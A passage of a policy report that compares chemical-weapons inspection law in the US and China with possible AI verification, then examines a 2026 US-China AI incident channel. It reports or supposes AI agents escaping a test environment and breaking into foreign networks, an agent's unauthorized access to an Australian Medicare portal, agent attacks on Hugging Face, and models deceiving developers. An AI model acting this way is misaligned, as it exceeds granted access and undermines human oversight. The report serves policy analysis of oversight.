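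The Huawei case is closer to a dispute between rivals, but Britain was a customer and could make access a condition of sale, which for years gave Huawei a reason to open its code. Beijing has no such leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not sell in mainland China. Huawei's code was valuable, but it was not enough by itself to let a reader build the company's equipment. An American developer's weights are the whole model, so it would have far more to lose from a Chinese centre in San Francisco than Huawei had from its centre in Banbury.

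## Chemical plant inspections as a legal duty in both the US and China

The United States and China both require private chemical companies to admit international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997 and has 193 members. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Huawei chose to open its code to Britain to protect its sales, but chemical companies have no choice, and their duty exists for the sake of other states. According to the US *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (Federal Register, 2006), treaty members agreed to these checks, which cover commercial firms, "in order to provide transparency".

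The treaty covers ordinary industry because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is also a raw material for plastics. The OPCW can also inspect plants that make none of the listed chemicals, because it thinks owners could convert some of these plants to weapons production.

### From national law to inspection

The system for commercial plants works in five steps:

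1. Each member passes a law that binds the companies on its territory.
2. Companies report to their government when they exceed set quantities. The treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with the most dangerous in Schedule 1. A plant must report a Schedule 3 chemical, for example, if it made more than 30 metric tons in a year.
3. The government sends the OPCW an annual declaration, which Article VI of the treaty requires, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) notes.
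4. The OPCW chooses plants and sends inspectors to compare them with the declarations.
5. The OPCW and the host government protect trade secrets. Inspectors may require only the information they need for the job.

By the end of 2024, 164 members had reported passing such a law, according to OPCW (2025). The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections that year.

| Kind of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
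|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Plants making other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

None of the inspections left an "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a doubt about compliance that inspectors could not settle. But 11 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and after 108 inspections the inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations. Trade records were worse, with exporting and importing countries giving different figures for 567 of the 807 reported transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals large enough to declare. China blamed such mismatches on different national methods of adding up trade data in its position paper on industry verification (People's Republic of China, 2023). That is probably right in most cases, but so many innocent errors would make a deliberate one harder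 to notice.

### The American law

Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 a year and a half after the treaty took effect. The State Department deals with the OPCW, and the Commerce Department collects company reports and escorts inspectors.

Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, they need a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue it promptly if officials show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it properly. Officials don't need to suspect the company of anything. A company that willfully blocks an authorized inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and its managers risk up to a year in prison.

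The Act also keeps this duty separate from government contracts. Officials may not make a company waive its constitutional rights in matters related to the treaty as a condition of a contract. In the dispute over Claude, by contrast, the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand broader access from Anthropic.

Several provisions protect companies' secrets:

- Inspectors may not see research, pricing or personnel data unless the treaty requires it.
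- An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, but environmental and workplace-safety officials may not. A company therefore has less reason to fear that a treaty inspection will lead to an unrelated fine.
- A company that loses trade secrets can sue the US government. Once it presents a plausible case, the government has to disprove it.
- An official who leaks confidential business information can go to prison for up to five years.

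Despite these secrecy rules, the Act requires the government to give companies' information to the OPCW and other treaty members where the treaty calls for it. The testing agreements between CAISI and AI developers contain no known equivalent requirement.

### The Chinese law

China wrote its main rules before the treaty took effect. The State Council issued the controlled-chemicals regulations in 1995 and amended them in 2011. They require anyone who makes, trades or uses the listed chemicals to report data and purposes to the authorities and accept official inspection. Companies need a special licence to produce most of these chemicals. The inspection provision does not require consent or a warrant.

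China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the system and houses the national office for the treaty, with local bodies below it (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2025). Its implementing rules, in force since 2019, list carrying out the treaty among their purposes. The Xinjiang Department of Industry and Information Technology (2019) told local officials to have companies prepare plans for receiving international inspectors.

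A company must also get the ministry's approval before it builds or expands many of these plants. Under Shanghai's penalty guidelines, officials can fine a company that doesn't get approval 10,000 to 30,000 yuan and order it to demolish the plant. The fine is at most a few thousand dollars, so demolition and the loss of a licence are probably much stronger deterrents. Beijing learns of a new chemical plant earlier through this approval than it learns of a new AI model through its registration rules.

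### How many sites and inspections

China has more inspectable plants than any other member. In 2015 it declared 1,425 industrial facilities, according to its official report, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2015)*. Comparable American figures count filings instead of plants. The Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025) lists 654 in one recent year, but one site can file more than once, and trading companies also file.

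The department counted 21 industry inspections in the same year, which cost companies an average of $11,928 each. American plants had received 100 inspections by 2008. China received its 500th in November 2024, bringing its share to more than a tenth of the world total since 1997, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024). The Chinese foreign ministry's higher figure of 710 by March 2025 apparently includes visits to sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons.

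Any one Chinese plant is still unlikely to be inspected in a given year. The treaty limits routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted chemicals to a combined 20 a year in each country. China declared 1,387 such facilities in 2015, so the OPCW would need almost 70 years to visit them all even if it used the full quota. The limit spares large chemical industries a heavy burden, but it also means that routine inspection alone cannot rule out cheating at plants the OPCW has not visited.

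### The American exceptions

The treaty does not allow reservations to its articles, but Congress wrote two exceptions into the 1998 Act. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and no sample taken in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.

The first exception conflicts most clearly with the treaty's rules on challenge inspections. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other government has no right to refuse. The treaty also lets the OPCW send samples to approved laboratories in several countries, which guards against dishonest or mistaken analysis. The second exception removes that safeguard.

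The critics included Jonathan Tucker and Amy Smithson, two American specialists on chemical weapons, who argued that other governments would claim the same exceptions, so the United States would lose access to the places it most wanted inspected. Critics said India had adopted a similar ban on exporting samples, though there is little evidence that other countries did the same.

The exceptions seem to have done little harm to routine inspections. No president is publicly known to have refused one, and only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved taking samples. The exceptions would matter much more in a serious dispute. If Washington suspected a Chinese plant and demanded entry, Beijing could cite the American law to justify refusing. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect, so nobody has tested how either country would respond.

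### Why other states have some reason to believe the results

Both countries accepted the same basic obligations, and China's complaints suggest that this matters to it. Its 2023 position paper called for "non-discriminatory" inspections, a fairer geographical spread, and fewer visits to plants using some Schedule 2 chemicals that now have large commercial markets. These changes would lighten the burden on China's own industry, but arguing over the frequency of inspections implies accepting them. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act imposes similar duties, requiring companies and universities to provide information and admit inspectors, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

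OPCW inspectors report to their own organization, so their findings depend much less on the host government's candour (*c* in the worked example) than an official statement does. The host still escorts them and can reject individual inspectors, which limits their independence. No court can review an American president's objection to an inspector.

Inspectors also have something physical to measure, so they do not have to judge whether a company is generally trustworthy. They can compare tanks, pipes and production records with the declared tonnage, and a chemical test can show whether a forbidden substance is present.

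Commercial interest helped too. Members restrict trade in listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and the Commerce Department warns that breaching the reporting duty could expose American companies to similar barriers. Companies also seem to have kept their secrets. After the first 100 American inspections, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Hosts Ceremony Marking Completion of 100 Industry Inspections* (2008) that no company had reported losing confidential business information. The bureau was praising its own program, and a company might not notice a theft, but companies would probably have complained to Congress about a serious leak.

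### What an inspector could check at an AI developer

A similar treaty for AI could start with the hardware. The most advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers, and a large data center is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and compare their serial numbers with sales records.

The number of chips matters because it determines how long a training run takes. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 training operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, would take about a month on 100,000 of these chips and about eight years on 1,000. A state could therefore hide a small cluster but could not use it to train a frontier model from scratch. Newer chips are faster, and better methods need fewer operations, so the members would have to keep lowering the number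 of chips that triggers a declaration. The chemical schedules have also become outdated, but far more slowly.

Counting chips does not reveal what they computed. Baker and colleagues propose attaching monitoring devices to AI hardware to check whether a developer has described its computing accurately. Inspectors could use the devices' records to re-run randomly chosen pieces of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust. If a developer had misreported 1% of the pieces, re-running 300 would expose at least one false record about 95% of the time. But different machines can produce slightly different numbers from the same computation, and inspectors would have to tell these differences apart from cheating. Britain's evaluators had a similar problem when Huawei's tools built different software from the same code.

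Inspectors could also test a finished model for dangerous abilities at the developer's site and take away only the agreed results. A ban like the American one on exporting chemical samples would make sense for model weights, since a copy of the weights would reveal far more than a chemical sample does.

Later compensation would be little use if an inspector stole the weights, since a rival state could keep using them whatever an American court decided. The exclusion of research data would also be hard to keep, because an AI inspector may need to know about training methods to judge whether a declaration is true, and these methods may be the company's most valuable secrets. This is a severe form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Equipment that showed inspectors only whether the developer had followed the rule would ease this trade-off, but each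 side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

Inspecting AI companies is also difficult because models can be copied. Diverting chemicals for a weapon reduces a plant's stock, and inspectors may notice the loss, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had secured a dangerous model in one data center and still miss a copy elsewhere. Counting chips helps less here, because running or modifying an existing model takes far less hardware than training a new one. Chips can also change hands secretly, as the reports about DeepSeek's H100s suggest.

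The two governments' aims may be a greater obstacle to AI inspections than the technology. Both renounced chemical weapons when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so inspectors were looking for something neither government officially wanted. Neither has renounced powerful AI, and both buy it for their armed forces. An agreement would have to permit most AI development and forbid some, and the two sides would need to agree on what is forbidden before anyone could inspect for it.

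A narrower agreement could leave that line for later and require only that each country declare its large computing clusters and let inspectors count the chips. The United States briefly required companies to report such clusters to its own officials under the 2023 order. If the United States and China exchanged these lists, each would know roughly how much training the other could do, without exposing any weights. Even this could take years to arrange. Governments began signing the chemical treaty in January 1993, but inspectors did not enter an American commercial plant under it until May 2000.

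## The US-China AI incident channel of 2026

The United States and China both admit international inspectors to their chemical plants, but they have agreed on nothing comparable for AI. In September 2026 they promised to hold talks about AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. The channel is only a confidence-building measure, so each government has to rely on the other to report honestly. By early December, no public statement showed that the channel was operating.

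### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, but that effort stalled. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised the governments to keep the new talks modest. They recommended that each delegation include technical experts, that the two sides exchange good practice, and that the talks exclude export controls.

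On September 20 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. The US proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent, however, told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line, and that he wanted a common view of the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state actors (interview carried in Chinese by Now Finance, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*). Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed a "first dialogue" on AI, but its remarks in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) did not mention an alert system.

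The main texts on the channel came out after Xi's state visit to Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet that the White House released late on September 25. Xinhua published China's list of outcomes the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House, September 25 | China, September 26 |
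|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

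The difference in names probably has little practical effect, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But many researchers reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. Without a shared definition, a government that wanted to stay quiet about an incident with an ordinary model could argue that the agreement didn't cover it. China's text kept "AI", which also casts some doubt on the White House's account of what Xi accepted.

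In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither September text includes such an exchange. It could be fairly limited, because the June executive order made the American tests of hacking ability classified, and the tests China requires before a chatbot's launch mostly concern forbidden content. Each side would have little to offer on the dangers that worry the other most, unless it shared more than its current rules produce.

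### Shenzhen and the missing November session

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), as published on the Chinese government's website, says Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's "safety risks" and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's own English site has "security risks" instead. The Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers both accidents and deliberate attacks, so it is unclear which Xi meant. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draft an action plan for the whole relationship. Xinhua's reports do not mention the incident channel or the exchange of testing practices.

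The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported Xi's call for human control of AI in general but did not mention military decisions. That makes the agreement easier for China to disown than the one from November 2024, when both governments published President Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

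It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November. The leaders discussed AI, and the governments may count that as the promised exchange, but neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session. On November 24, a photo caption with a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the business outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. Officials may have met in private, but if so, they have announced no definition of an incident and no shared test.

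The United States hosts the next G20 summit in December, and both leaders said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits. Neither China's September list nor Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen mentions any AI business for the G20 summit. The Trump administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the Washington visit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Any details of the channel are therefore more likely to come from bilateral talks than from the G20.

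### From a laboratory to the other capital

A government must learn of an incident before it can warn the other country. Suppose a frontier developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself. The agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the network of a shipping company in the rival country. Nobody is hurt, and the developer notices three days later. The table shows where the news goes next, first for a developer in California whose agent has entered a network in Shanghai, then for a developer in Hangzhou whose agent has entered one in Los Angeles.

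| Stage | Developer in California | Developer in Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices | Discretion. Six companies promised internal monitoring in the September accord, but nobody enforces it. | Discretion. The registration rules do not cover models that a company keeps for itself. |
| The company tells its government | Law, if the event meets California's definition. Contract, if the company's unpublished testing agreement requires a report. Otherwise discretion. | Law, if the event counts as a reportable cybersecurity incident. Otherwise discretion, until an agency asks. |
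| The news reaches the officials who run the channel | Discretion. California may pass reports to federal agencies but need not. | Law, as far as the central internet regulator, for the most serious incidents. Discretion after that. |
| The government warns its rival | Discretion. Law and contract limit the detail it can give. | Discretion. Secrecy law stops the company from giving the warning by itself. |

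The California developer might not have to tell anyone. Under the state's SB 53, a "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that hurts nobody would probably not qualify unless the agent had deceived the developer to get out. If it did qualify, the company would have 15 days to report it.

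Chinese law allows much less time. The internet regulator's rules, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above a set severity, and give provincial officials one more hour to pass the worst cases to Beijing. But the rules seem designed for operators whose own networks have been harmed, and they may not cover a developer whose agent damaged a network in Los Angeles. The National Intelligence Law would help only if an agency already suspected something.

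The next stage is hard to trace in both countries. Bessent and He held the September talks as part of trade negotiations, and neither man's staff monitors AI models. The American officials most likely to understand the incident work at CAISI or the National Security Agency, and their Chinese counterparts probably work for the internet regulator or the security services. No public rule specifies when any of these bodies should alert the negotiators, or whether the negotiators will run the channel.

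The final decision is political in both capitals. An American official who revealed a company's trade secrets without legal authority would commit a crime, but a warning need not contain any. The two systems differ more clearly in what a company may do if its government stays silent. The California developer could generally contact the shipping company in Shanghai and help it remove the agent, so China would have a second chance to learn of the problem. A developer in Hangzhou that wrote to someone in Los Angeles without permission would risk a charge of leaking secrets.

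News of an AI incident can travel slowly even between allies. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Australia is one of America's closest intelligence partners, but its government learned of the access only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The Australian prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI noticed the access late, or noticed it early and took months to investigate or decide what to do.

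If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, China could easily have taken three months of silence as a sign of espionage. The American proposal might not have prevented that, because a breach with minor effects may not count as a national security threat. A lower threshold would cover such breaches, but both governments would have to handle more alerts, most of them about events that turned out to be harmless.

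Bessent's idea is for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This works poorly for open-weight models, which many leading Chinese developers publish. Someone in a third country could run one of these models on rented computers and lose control of it. The developer in China would have no logs and might learn of the incident from the news. Beijing could then fail to warn Washington even though it had concealed nothing.

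### What a warning or a silence would prove

A government has little reason to invent an embarrassing accident, so a warning would usually be good evidence that something had gone wrong. The other government would find it harder to believe that it was an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a university research center in Beijing, has warned that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation. They could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, since a government that had ordered one could blame a runaway AI agent once the victim noticed.

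A warning would be more convincing if it came before the victim noticed the intrusion and included enough detail to stop it. A state that was spying on purpose would lose its access by sending such a warning, so sending one suggests that the intrusion was unintended. The same detail could reveal the agent's capabilities and how it got in, so sending the warning would also harm an honest government.

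The two sides may also disagree about who is to blame. Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management was responsible for an earlier attack by the company's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, and that the laboratories could slow down at any time. He was treating the company as separate from the state. A Chinese official who sees American firms as an extension of their government might still hold Washington responsible.

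The channel will be quiet most of the time. Suppose each of the four stages in the table works 80% of the time, so that about 41% of serious incidents lead to a warning. A Chinese official who thinks there is a 30% chance that an American developer has had a serious incident this year should then lower that estimate only to about 20% after hearing nothing. If only 10% of incidents led to warnings, the estimate would fall to 28%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that silence will not reassure either side much until the channel has a record of being used to report serious incidents.

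Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to talk regularly before an emergency. An incident in February 2023 supports their argument. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Officials who exchange small reports every month would find it more awkward to ignore an urgent one. But because the channel grew out of trade talks, a serious trade dispute could still interrupt it.

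### What each side says about the other

American complaints about China's honesty in AI mostly concern theft and evasion. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Training a model on another model's answers, called distillation, can copy abilities that were expensive to develop. US officials' allegations about DeepSeek's military ties and restricted chips add to the suspicion. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the Trump administration had pressured Anthropic to disable two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

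Before the Washington visit, Trump dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Even after agreeing to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the US to keep its lead. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Trump would not let the dialogue slow American developers.

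Chinese officials and state-backed media, in turn, treated the American executives' calls for slower development as a tactic to preserve the US lead. Asia Times (2026) reported that before the September summit, state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They also predicted tighter controls on China's AI industry. The dispute over chips remained open after Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

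Some people on each side worry that the accusations will damage the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, criticized an Anthropic policy memo for attributing China's progress to "illicit extraction" and loopholes. Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue* quotes him as saying this would make technical safety dialogue "harder, not easier". Not all Chinese experts are hostile. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Xi also took a cooperative tone in public in September, proposing that the two countries "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

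This distrust comes mostly from commercial rivalry, suspected theft and competition for military power, and little of it from how either state gets access to its companies. If China repealed the National Intelligence Law, Anthropic would still object to distillation and American officials would still restrict chips. Chinese commentators would still see export controls as an attempt to hold China back, even if Congress made testing compulsory.

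Nearly all the evidence of distrust based on legal access concerns subjects other than the incident channel. American regulators cited Chinese law when they acted against Huawei, and US lawmakers worried that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China. On the Chinese side, the main evidence is the reaction to AlphaGo among military researchers, whose view did not depend on any Western compulsory-access law. None of the officials quoted here on the incident channel cited the other country's laws as a reason to doubt its warnings.

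Officials may not say publicly what they believe, since negotiators who want a deal are unlikely to announce that the other side's companies cannot speak freely. The law could also matter without anyone mentioning it, because Chinese secrecy rules would make an engineer's account of an accident in Hangzhou hard to trust. On the evidence so far, legal access gives each side a reason to discount particular statements but does not appear to be the main cause of the distrust.

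### What remains undisclosed

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Both points remain open. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the two sides needed to use the November talks to agree first on what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. According to the account, people close to the Chinese negotiators said there had been too little time to cover specifics in September.

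The governments have not announced:

- a threshold more exact than "serious" incidents or threats to national security;
- who will staff the line, at what hours, and with what technical training;
- any duty on companies to report incidents so that their government can pass them on;
- what the receiving side may ask after an alert, and whether the sender has to answer.

The lack of a duty on companies to report incidents may be the most important gap. Even a well-staffed line is useless for an incident that the developer keeps to itself. The US has no federal law requiring companies to report, and China, which could quickly impose a requirement through its internet regulator, has not announced any plan to do so.

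Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could build trust and institutions first while federal cooperation moved slowly. The state cannot run a diplomatic hotline, but it already receives incident reports from developers. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents, without naming the companies. If the state publishes these summaries, Beijing could compare them with the warnings it receives from Washington. If California counted several serious incidents in a year when Washington sent no warnings, that would be evidence that the channel was not working.
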